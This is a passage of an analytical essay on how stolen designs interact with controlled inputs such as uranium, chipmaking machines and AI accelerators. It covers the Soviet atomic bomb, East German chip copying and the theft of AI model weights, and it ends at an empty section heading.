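# Stolen designs and controlled production inputs, from the atomic bomb to AI accelerators

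## What a stolen design gives a thief and what it leaves out

Spies, bribed employees and hackers have stolen the designs of many advanced technologies, but a design alone is often not enough to build the thing. The thief may also need a rare material, a precision machine or people who have done the work before, and governments have tried to exploit this by controlling the supply. From 1944, for instance, the United States and Britain tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, whose agents were already collecting plans for the atomic bomb. Similarly, a thief can copy the files that make up a trained AI model, but the model runs well only on suitable chips, and the United States restricts the sale of the best ones.

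Some kinds of technology are easier to move than others. In *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, an April 1982 report reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1982), the CIA counted scientific and technical information, know-how, critical materials, "keystone" manufacturing and test equipment, and end products as technology. A thief needs only a camera to steal technical information, but photographs can't supply a turbine alloy or a furnace.

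### Designs, processes and working products

A design describes the finished article, including its dimensions, materials and circuit layout. A manufacturing process is the series of steps, settings and checks a factory uses to make the article, and much of it may never appear on the drawings. Some stolen goods, such as computers, already work as they are, so the thief doesn't need a factory to use them.

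The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a report to the Pentagon, made similar distinctions. Its task force of American executives and officials drew on studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductor devices, and ranked design and manufacturing know-how above anything else a rival might acquire. The task force advised officials to judge most finished products only by their "intrinsic utility", meaning what the buyer could do with them, because taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and builds it.

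The task force also ranked 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. A turnkey factory, which the seller hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Engineering documents and technical data came seventh, and the sale of a product without maintenance data fourteenth. The members admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, and they had willing sellers in mind. The Defense Science Board found that in the most effective transfers, the receiver asks for information, tries it out and comes back with new questions, over several years. A thief with stolen drawings is usually worse placed than a willing seller's customer, because the thief has nobody to ask unless an insider at the victim's firm keeps answering questions.

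### Inputs, chokepoints and skill

A production input is a material, part, machine or skill needed to turn a design into a working product. Highly enriched uranium is one example. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reports that American college students have sketched plausible atomic bombs from unclassified information, and that the major technical barrier to building one is fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in the bomb's core).

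A chokepoint is a production input that few suppliers can provide, so they or their governments can deny it to others. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped a sale that would have given China its first one, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The 1976 task force's idea of "keystone" equipment is related. If a production line needs one special machine and the rest of its equipment is general-purpose, withholding that machine stops the line.

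Scholars disagree about what counts as a chokepoint. The book chapter *Technology and Economic Statecraft* defines a chokepoint in physical goods as leverage over an input that a task cannot continue without. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, argues for looking at single products, since a firm may sell one item that is a strong chokepoint and others that customers can easily replace. In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums complains that the term has no clear definition and that some writers use it for any leading market position. His main argument is that chokepoints may not last, because a buyer who loses access to an input has a strong reason to design it out. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, did this when it replaced the American firm Qualcomm's chips in one of its phones. This is a good reason to doubt that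 chokepoints last, but it does not settle how useful a temporary one is to a government that may only need to slow a thief for some years.

Officials find skill the hardest input to put on a list. People learn tacit knowledge by doing the work and by working with others. Documents do not fully convey it, and research since 1974 has tried to explain why. The airframe specialists on the 1976 task force spoke of "corporate memory", the experience that a company's staff hold as a group. Governments can restrict the teaching of such skill, if not the skill itself. The task force worried about American consultants setting up factories in communist countries and about students from those countries at American technical institutes.

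### Weights, accelerators and inference

An AI model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights and the matching software can run the model. Running a model to produce output is called inference. It is usually done on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, which can run any model that fits in their memory.

Stolen weights therefore look much more like a working product than a blueprint. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from thieves who can read a chip's memory, describes weights as holding the whole investment in training in "compact, executable form". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a slightly more cautious passage from Nevo and colleagues, which says that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The nearest precedent may be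 ordinary software. In 2011, Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, put stolen control software into use within three months. There was no confirmed public case of AI weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the argument has to rely on evidence from other technologies.

A thief who steals a model still needs hardware to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes when an actor gets the weights from when it can use them effectively, which also requires "complements". Accelerators are the obvious complement. Unlike fissile material, they are general-purpose goods that many states already own, and a chip bought to run one model can immediately run a stolen one if the model fits on it.

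### How theft and denial change the date

When a project has several parts, the binding constraint is the step that takes longest and so sets the finish date. If engineers finish a bomb's design in 1950 and the uranium plant opens in 1953, the plant is the binding constraint. Project managers know the same idea as the critical path, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the auditors of the US Congress, defines as the longest path through the sequence of activities. According to Commey, parallel tasks are all complete when the slowest is complete, while the times of sequential tasks add up. If a design takes D years and an input takes I years, the product arrives after max(D, I) years when the two proceed in parallel and after D + I years when one must follow the other.

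Suppose a state needs four years to design a weapon and two years to obtain the material for it, and works on both at once. The weapon is ready after four years. If its spies steal most of the design and cut that work to one year, the weapon is ready after two years, when the material arrives. The theft has saved two years, even though it took three off the design work. If a foreign embargo stretches the search for material to five years, the theft saves no time, because the weapon takes five years with or without the stolen design.

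| | Design (years) | Input (years) | Product, parallel work | Product, one task after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, no control | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Theft only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Control only | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Theft and control | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The delay from a control is how much longer the same builder takes to get the product than it would without the control. In the parallel column, the embargo delays a state that does its own design work by one year, from four to five, and delays the thief by three, from two to five. The difference comes from what schedulers call float, the time a task can slip before the finish date moves. Without the theft, the search for material has two years of float, so an embargo that added only two years would not delay the weapon. The theft removes that float, so each year the embargo adds to the search delays the weapon by a year. A control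 on inputs can therefore delay a fast thief substantially while barely delaying a slow designer.

This depends on the work being done in parallel. A state can mine uranium before it knows how to build a bomb, but a factory cannot make the moulds for a turbine blade before it knows the blade's shape. If the input has to wait for the design, the theft saves three years with or without the embargo (last column). A thief may also steal the means of making the input, which shortens the task that the control was meant to lengthen.

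Unlike the thief in the example so far, who only waits, the rival in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) responds to delays. The paper's model grew out of earlier work on slowing a hostile state's nuclear weapons programme, with tools such as military strikes or "embargoes on key materials". One side has a limited budget and chooses which tasks to delay. The other side sees the choice and reschedules to finish as early as it can, either by paying to speed up tasks or by switching to a different technology, such as another way of enriching uranium. A task takes its normal time, plus the delay the first side imposed, minus any time the second side saves by speeding it up.

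In the worked example, suppose the thief knows a clumsier route to the material that takes three years and uses nothing under embargo. The weapon then arrives after three years, so the embargo delays it by one year instead of three. Each route takes as long as its slowest requirement, but the builder can choose the fastest route, so a control can delay the builder only as long as the fastest way around it does. Buyers can also stock up before a control begins, as Chinese firms did before the American chip controls of October 2022. Baums reports that ASML's sales to China rose by 64.8 per cent year over year.

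### The first unit and the ones after it

A control can limit output per year even if it doesn't delay the first product. Suppose that under an embargo, smugglers supply enough material for one weapon a year, starting after two years, while open trade would have supplied enough for fifty a year from the same date. The embargo doesn't delay the first weapon, but after ten years of production the state has ten weapons instead of five hundred.

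Huawei makes AI accelerators, so the controls on chipmaking machines did not prevent a first unit, but they are harder to produce in volume. According to AI Frontiers, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 in 2025, whereas China had legally imported around a million downgraded chips from the American company Nvidia the year before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts far more Huawei chips, 800,000 in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even so, it puts Huawei's total computing power at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

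Whether a thief needs one copy or many depends on the product. A state's neighbours have to take even one atomic bomb into account, while an air force can do very little with one jet engine. AI models fall in between. A thief with enough hardware to run one copy can study the model, remove its safeguards and put it to some use, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the cost of running a stolen model as widely as its owner does well above the cost of training it.

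### Why delay is hard to measure

Five questions make cases comparable: what the thief took, what was still missing, who controlled it, how the thief eventually obtained it, and how long that took. Historians can often answer all five, but the last answer gives only the elapsed time. Calculating how long the control delayed the thief would also require knowing when the thief would have finished without it, which nobody can observe.

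In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry trailed the American one by eight to nine years. According to Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA put more of the blame on poor Soviet production and management than on export controls, which it judged only "possibly" a factor. Merton also describes 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union. Years later many of them stood unused, and 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand with tracing paper, so a ban on those photocopiers would have done the Soviet Union very little harm. Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls hurt is how hard Moscow lobbied against them, but the lobbying doesn't show how many years they added to the gap.

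Complexity, rather than an embargo, could also explain why copying a stolen design is slow. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complicated that imitation no longer saves time or money. If they are right, a thief who could freely buy every input might still take a decade, and attributing the whole delay to an embargo would overstate the embargo's effect.

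The Defense Science Board called technological lead time "extremely perishable" because a lagging country advances through its own work and the general spread of knowledge. The task force wanted officials to compare what a country would gain immediately from a purchase with what it would have achieved later anyway, which means guessing how fast it would advance. A control may also change that pace. Baums argues that Chinese chip buyers had largely ignored local suppliers until American restrictions left them no choice. If so, a control that sets a country back by years at first may later help it recover some of that time.

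AI Frontiers considers how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the Dutch refusal. It argues that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received at least one extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more, the Chinese government would probably have invested more money, and SMIC would then likely have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC of Taiwan. Each step is reasonable, but only the first is close to a documented fact.

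Official reviewers have also struggled to measure the effects of export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) concluded that controls cannot completely block a programme to build weapons of mass destruction but can buy valuable time, and called the benefits "hard to measure". Data on the costs were lacking too. The National Academies found in 1987 that the categories on the American control list did not match those under which firms reported their exports. An estimate of delay is more reliable when the builder left a production plan dated before the control, or when a similar firm kept its supplies and shows roughly what would have happened without the control.

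## 1944 to 1953: the attempt to keep uranium from the Soviet Union

In June 1944, thirteen months before the first atomic explosion, the United States and Britain founded an agency to buy up the world's uranium. They wanted ore for their own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and to keep it from other countries, chiefly the Soviet Union. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb that closely followed the stolen American design. The Soviets used uranium from sources the agency did not control.

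Reactors turn a small part of the natural uranium inside them into plutonium, which chemists then separate out. A country therefore needs many tons of natural uranium to make a few kilograms of plutonium.

### The Combined Development Trust

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the agreement that created the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944. The Trust's main function, according to a State Department footnote to a note by Lilienthal, an American atomic official, was to secure uranium and thorium outside the United States and the British Empire. Thorium is another metal that reactors can turn into fissile material. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. His staff first had to locate the ore, and they went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the National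 Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

The best ore came from the Belgian Congo. On 26 September 1944 Belgium agreed to sell the Trust about 3.44 million pounds (some 1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, on terms that Spaak (1944) set out in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. The two governments promised to help reopen the mine, and they gained first refusal on all other Congolese uranium and thorium during the contract and for ten years afterward. The Trust also sought deposits in Portugal, Brazil and the Indian state of Travancore.

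In a letter of 3 December 1945 to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, Groves reported that the countries of the Combined Development Trust controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). He called Soviet ore "far inferior" and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use it unless it completely disregarded the cost. He put the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

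In the same letter, Groves told Patterson that the Trust's group held only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored cost. The Soviet Union and Argentina shared the other 65 per cent. He also said that controlling the whole world supply was impossible. The 97 per cent figure covered existing mines, not all the ore in the ground. A share of output was also a poor guide to whether a rival could find 100 tons, which was less than a tenth of the amount covered by the Belgian contract alone.

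The Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw the Trust, discussed the letter soon afterwards. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, someone pointed out that the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would need a "revolution in extraction technique", and Groves said there was no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. He hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The members reaffirmed the policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits.

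### What the spies delivered

Moscow obtained its first important secret well before the Trust existed. As the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report in October 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on it. A year later the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet project, read the report and judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Kurchatov saw more than 200 intelligence reports, according to Oleynikov (2000), *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. In 1943, after learning that the Americans had a working reactor, he decided to concentrate on plutonium, according to Chernyshev (2025), a history of the Soviet programme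 from the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov.

The Soviet Union got details of the plutonium bomb from spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, sent "detailed information", according to a review of Holloway's book on the subject in The New York Review of Books. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, told Moscow how the bomb compressed its plutonium, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history. *Atomic spies*, an online reference article, says Fuchs's reports corroborated those of Hall and of David Greenglass, another spy at the laboratory, which must have reassured the Soviet secret police chief, who feared false information. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the engineer Oscar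 Seborer also passed on design information between 1944 and 1946, and that his role stayed hidden for 70 years.

Kurchatov followed the American route closely. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes the first Soviet reactor and the first bomb as almost exact copies of American ones. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), an American foundation, Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". They were well placed to use the stolen information because, as Holloway points out, the Soviet Union had a strong community of nuclear physicists. In 1941, before any of the stolen papers arrived, two of these physicists had made their own estimate of how much material a bomb would need.

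None of this supplied any uranium, but one spy could report on the Trust itself. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent and a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was secretary to the Combined Policy Committee, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by the American intelligence analyst Lowenhaupt.

### Seven tons in May 1945

The Soviet Union entered the war with very little uranium. Nearly all its known deposits were in Central Asia, and Mellor (2021) describes them in *Soviet uranium boosters* as scattered and poor. The ore at the oldest mine, in what is now Kyrgyzstan, held between 0.14 and 4.52 per cent uranium oxide, and uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. At the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons. Work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and a large search in 1943 and 1944 found no new deposits.

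Buying abroad did not help the Soviet Union much either. In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium compounds from American firms through Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme. Groves allowed the sale because refusing would have hinted at the American project and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. Oleynikov gives the amount as 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds.

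Soviet mines produced 2 tons of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, by Chernyshev's figures. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Mellor reports that the secret police, who had taken over the mines, counted 430 tons of ore that spring. The oxide and ore figures are compatible, since 430 tons of ore with a uranium content of one or two per cent contain only four to nine tons of uranium.

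Chernyshev argues that, because of this shortage, an earlier political decision would hardly have brought the bomb forward. Stalin made the project a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima, although spies had been delivering intelligence for three years. Chernyshev thinks a crash programme in 1943 would soon have run out of uranium. His article is an anniversary tribute, and in it he writes that the country succeeded "without any assistance", although his own figures show how much foreign uranium and German expertise the project used. But the evidence supports his argument about the shortage. The wartime search had found nothing, and the richest ore the Soviet Union later mined lay in territory under German control until 1945. An earlier start might have brought forward other work, such as making pure graphite for the reactors, but it could not have given the Soviet Union access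 to those mines.

### Uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia

On 3 May 1945 a Soviet search party that included the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin reached Berlin, dressed as secret police colonels. The two men learned from a factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium, but not where it had gone. Military counterintelligence arrested one of the company's managers and obtained the name of a town, Neustadt. About twenty German towns had that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the last of the ten, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery, next to barrels of lead. Another team found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

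Oleynikov quotes Kurchatov's 1946 figure of 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds for the Soviet haul. Chernyshev adds 35 tons of metal and estimates that all of it could yield 150 to 200 tons of metallic uranium. The Americans had tried to keep this uranium from the Soviets. They bombed the Oranienburg factory on Groves's orders and, according to Holloway, removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over to Soviet troops. They took far more than they left behind, but the remainder was roughly enough to load both the first Soviet research reactor, which needed about 46 tons, and the first production reactor, which needed 150.

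Soviet troops occupied the old uranium mines at Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, in August 1945. On 23 November the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at cost plus a normal profit. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks Stalin's officials may have modelled it on the Trust's contract with Belgium, which their spies had told them about. Groves sent his letter about the 97 per cent ten days after the treaty was signed. The mines were short of workers, and nearly half of the 7,966 people employed there in 1948 were German prisoners of war. In 1949 the Czechoslovak government began sending convicts as well.

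The largest supply turned out to be across the border, in the Saxon part of the Erzgebirge mountains. The chemist Martin Klaproth had discovered uranium in ore from this district in 1789, but nobody in August 1945 knew how much was there. Soviet geologists found out in 1946. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the atomic project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union.

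Central Asian ore took longer to obtain because the deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were so remote that roads and other facilities took years to build. Camp prisoners did much of the mining. According to Chernyshev, about 73 per cent of the uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

### From ore to plutonium

The Soviet Union again turned to Germans to make the very pure uranium metal that reactors need. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium for the German project, went to a plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. His process used distilled calcium, and a factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany received orders for 30 tons of it a month. By comparison, American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses.

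This gave the United States another input to control. It had put vacuum pumps on its export control list in April 1946, which blocked an order from the Soviet trading office in New York. In 1947 American officers in Germany also stopped shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel that the Bitterfeld factory needed. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case, calls the extent to which these controls slowed the programme, if at all, "problematical", but thinks they made Soviet-bloc industry manufacture a wider range of products.

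Kurchatov's team started the research reactor on 25 December 1946. The production reactor, at what is now Ozersk in the Urals, began operating on 19 June 1948 and reached full power three days later. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that over 20,000 prisoners were working at the site in late 1947. The chemical plant that separated the plutonium opened in December 1948. A third plant made the metal parts in August 1949, and the bomb exploded on the 29th.

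Those last dates suggest that plutonium was the limiting factor, since the designers tested the bomb in the same month the parts were ready. The Soviet plan of 1945 had set the test for 1947, but Stalin's officials had to postpone it. Chernyshev does not say how much of the two-year delay was due to uranium and how much to everything else a new industry has to learn.

### What American analysts expected

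The Trust made a strong impression on American intelligence. On 31 October 1946, the analysts who would soon form part of the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The start of that range was four months after the actual test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the estimates then became less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

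Steury attributes much of the error to the analysts' confidence that the Soviet Union was short of ore. Bitterfeld's calcium output implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys more. In June 1947 they estimated that the country had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and decided that this could not support the two large reactors that the calcium output suggested. They seem to have overlooked how much reactor fuel the 514 tons of oxide could provide. Converted to metal, it would have loaded the actual Soviet production reactor nearly three times.

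Scientists outside the agency were often even more confident. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed a Manhattan Project laboratory, telling a reporter in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was at least four years away and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

The forecasters assumed the control was working, so the gap between their dates and the real one shows how far they overrated it. That gap doesn't measure the delay the control caused.

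### How much time the theft and the uranium saved

Estimates of the time saved differ partly because they refer to different parts of the project.

| Source of help | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | "Months or even years" off the programme | Holloway, as reported by the Carnegie Corporation |
| Espionage | One to two years | Unnamed historians, in MiGFlug |
| Captured German uranium | One year | Khariton's memory of Kurchatov's view, in Oleynikov |
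| Captured German uranium | "Several years" off the start of the reactor | Kurchatov's words to Khariton, in Chernyshev |

Both figures for the uranium come from one remark by Kurchatov to Khariton, so they are not independent estimates. Holloway also gives a year, but for the experimental reactor, not the bomb. One year is easier to believe than several, because without the German stock Kurchatov would have had to wait for ore from Jáchymov and Saxony, where large-scale mining was under way within about a year of the war's end. According to a later CIA assessment, the German scientists at Elektrostal probably brought forward uranium metal production by six to twelve months in 1946. This saving overlaps with the one from the captured oxide, which had to be purified before a reactor could use it, so the two should not be added together.

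The estimate that espionage saved one to two years is harder to judge. If the supply of plutonium set the date of the test, much of the time that Fuchs and Hall saved on the bomb's design did not bring the test forward. But stolen information also helped Kurchatov choose plutonium and copy a working reactor, which shortened the slowest part of the project. A saving of one to two years is possible if much of it came from the reactors. Chernyshev also ranks intelligence first only up to 1945 and gives Soviet work the main credit from 1946 to 1949.

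No similar estimate exists for the delay that the Trust caused, but the dates give some idea of its size. The Americans took 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test, in July 1945. The Soviet Union took 32, from December 1946 to August 1949. If the uranium shortage caused a long delay, most of it probably came before the first Soviet reactor started. For most of the war, the Soviet project was a small laboratory effort in a country fighting for survival, and it would have been small without the Trust too. The Trust could therefore have delayed the project mainly in the 16 months between Stalin's decision in August 1945 and the reactor's start in December 1946, and the German uranium shortened that wait.

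A delay of well over a year to the first bomb therefore looks unlikely. But a country copying a proven design might have moved faster than the pioneer, so there could have been some further delay after 1946 even though the two countries took equal times. On the other hand, the Manhattan Project would have bought most of the Congo's ore for its own use anyway, so the Soviet Union might have had trouble buying it even without a policy of denial.

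### Nineteen kilograms against 950

The Soviet Union was still far behind the United States after its first test. Chernyshev puts the Soviet plutonium stock at 19 kilograms at the end of 1949, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms. The United States had 235 bombs that year.

The Trust was responsible for at most part of this gap. By then the Soviet Union had accumulated about 25 per cent as much uranium as the United States, but only 2 per cent as much plutonium. Most of the difference came from the American head start. The United States had three production reactors running by early 1945 and later added a fourth, whereas the only Soviet one had run for eighteen months. A shortage of uranium may have discouraged the Soviet Union from building more reactors sooner.

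The Soviet uranium supply caught up quickly. Chernyshev puts it at 86 per cent of the American supply in 1949. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb with enriched uranium, which Chernyshev says allowed it to increase its arsenal severalfold. The enriched uranium came from large separation plants, and centrifuges arrived later in the decade. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, the year the CIA had thought most likely for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

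### Why the control failed

Groves had acknowledged this weakness in December 1945, when he noted that Soviet ore was usable if the Soviet government disregarded the cost. The government did so, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. A private mining company would have left much of that ore in the ground, but the Soviet state could direct soldiers, prisoners and whole districts to mining it. The Trust's purchases raised the price of uranium for the Soviet government, but it was prepared to pay almost anything.

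The control also depended on a mistaken idea of how rare uranium was. Before 1939 there was little reason to look for it because miners mainly wanted the radium that occurs with it, so the known deposits were a poor sample of what existed. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that once uranium became a priority, prospectors could find it in many geological settings. The Trust could sign contracts in Brussels and Lisbon, but it could not buy ore in places the Red Army occupied. According to Chernyshev, prospectors in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe eventually found more than 50 deposits with reserves of 84,000 tons, enough to load the first production reactor more than 500 times.

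## 1960s to 1989: Western chip designs in Soviet and East German factories

The Soviet Union ended its uranium shortage by mining. In microelectronics, the missing input was a factory that could make very small structures almost without error. From the late 1960s, Soviet and East German engineers copied many Western computers and chips. The copies often worked, but they came late, and the most advanced ones cost far too much to make.

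### From a photograph to a working chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a slice of silicon called a wafer. To copy one, engineers open its case, photograph the top layer under a microscope, strip it off with acid and photograph the next. They can draw the whole circuit from the pictures, but can learn much less about the temperatures, gases and timings the maker used.

To build each layer of a chip, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it. Workers then etch the pattern or add material, and repeat the process for the next layer, which has to line up with the one below. The finest lines in a memory chip of the late 1980s were about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so an invisible speck of dust could ruin the chip. Chipmakers therefore need clean rooms with filtered air, and extremely pure silicon and chemicals.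 Some chips on a wafer still fail, and the share that work is called the yield.

In a simple model, fatal defects fall at random. If a chip has area A and the wafer has D fatal defects per unit of area, the yield is e^(−AD). East Germany's one-megabit memory chip measured 12.6 by 4.53 millimetres, or 0.57 square centimetres. Suppose 200 of these chips fit on a wafer, and processing the wafer costs 1,000 marks however many work.

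| Fatal defects per square centimetre | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 150 | 7 |
| 1 | 57% | 113 | 9 |
| 3 | 18% | 36 | 28 |
| 5 | 6% | 12 | 87 |
| 8 | 1% | 2 | 480 |

The factory in the bottom row pays about 70 times as much per working chip as the one in the top row, although both have the same design. The chip's size is the only real figure, but the pattern holds generally.

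An inferior lithography machine also raises the cost of a working chip. If its narrowest lines are one and a half times as wide, the same circuit takes up 2.25 times the area, so fewer chips fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. With one defect per square centimetre, the cost rises from 9 marks to 41.

### Copying under an embargo

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a common family of Eastern Bloc computers on IBM's System/360. This gave its engineers a proven design and let them use software already written for IBM machines. East Germany did much of the copying. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) cites research showing that East German experts had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. East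 German factories later copied processors from the American firms Zilog and Intel.

Western governments tried to stop this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, whose members included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced them under its own laws. The lists began with arms and nuclear goods and grew to cover civilian products with possible military uses. The United States pressed for stricter enforcement after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

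Eastern Bloc buyers evaded the export control lists by using front companies, which ordered goods for an apparently harmless customer and sent them on. In November 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that Richard Müller, a West German trader, had bought through a company in South Africa and was shipping to the Soviet Union. Smuggling could supply single machines, but a chip factory needs many machines that work together, along with spare parts and people who can repair them.

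East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had one department for machine building and embargoed goods and another for electronics. The CIA's *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic* stated that Soviet intelligence would certainly receive everything the East Germans collected.

### The one-megabit chip

In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party received a report that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics. According to *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* (Marotz, 2021), the government turned to espionage and put billions into research. In 1986 it commissioned a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit DRAM, the standard type of chip for a computer's working memory. The centre worked with Carl Zeiss Jena, a large optical firm that also built the country's chipmaking equipment.

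On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. Companies often submitted such wish lists. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, a source code-named "Zelter" delivered information on making highly integrated circuits in May 1988 and a memory chip in June. On 3 September another source, "Joker", supplied the technology for the one-megabit chip. The Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled.

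Nine days after Joker's delivery, the developers presented their own chip, the U61000, to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. Joker's material therefore came too late to help with the first chip, though it could still have helped the factory improve its process. *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) reports that officials at the Politburo unrolled a metres-long printout of the chip's layout. Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* reports that employees had swapped the original chip for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and that one of them kept the original.

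The Dresden centre made the chip only in small quantities. Marotz reports that each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. The DDR Museum in Berlin identifies that counterpart as a Toshiba chip that had already been in mass production for two years. The ratio is rough because the two Germanies had different currencies. In 1988 a Deutsche Mark traded unofficially for about 4.4 East German marks, so if the comparison treats the two as equal, the real ratio was nearer 23. Even at that ratio, East Germany could not have sold the chip abroad at a profit.

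Low yield probably explains only part of the difference. In the model above, if the Western factory had a yield of 75 per cent, Dresden's would have to be below 1 per cent for its chips to cost a hundred times as much. A small output also raises the cost per chip, because the cost of research and equipment is spread over fewer chips. East Germany could mass-produce simpler chips. Its largest semiconductor plant, at Frankfurt an der Oder, made 110 million integrated circuits in 1989.

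Stolen material was a small part of the East German chip effort. Between 1977 and 1989, the Stasi supplied Carl Zeiss Jena with goods and documents worth just over 8 million Deutsche Marks, while the government spent billions. Espionage did little to reduce the cost of equipment, materials and failed wafers.

### What the Stasi's reports were worth

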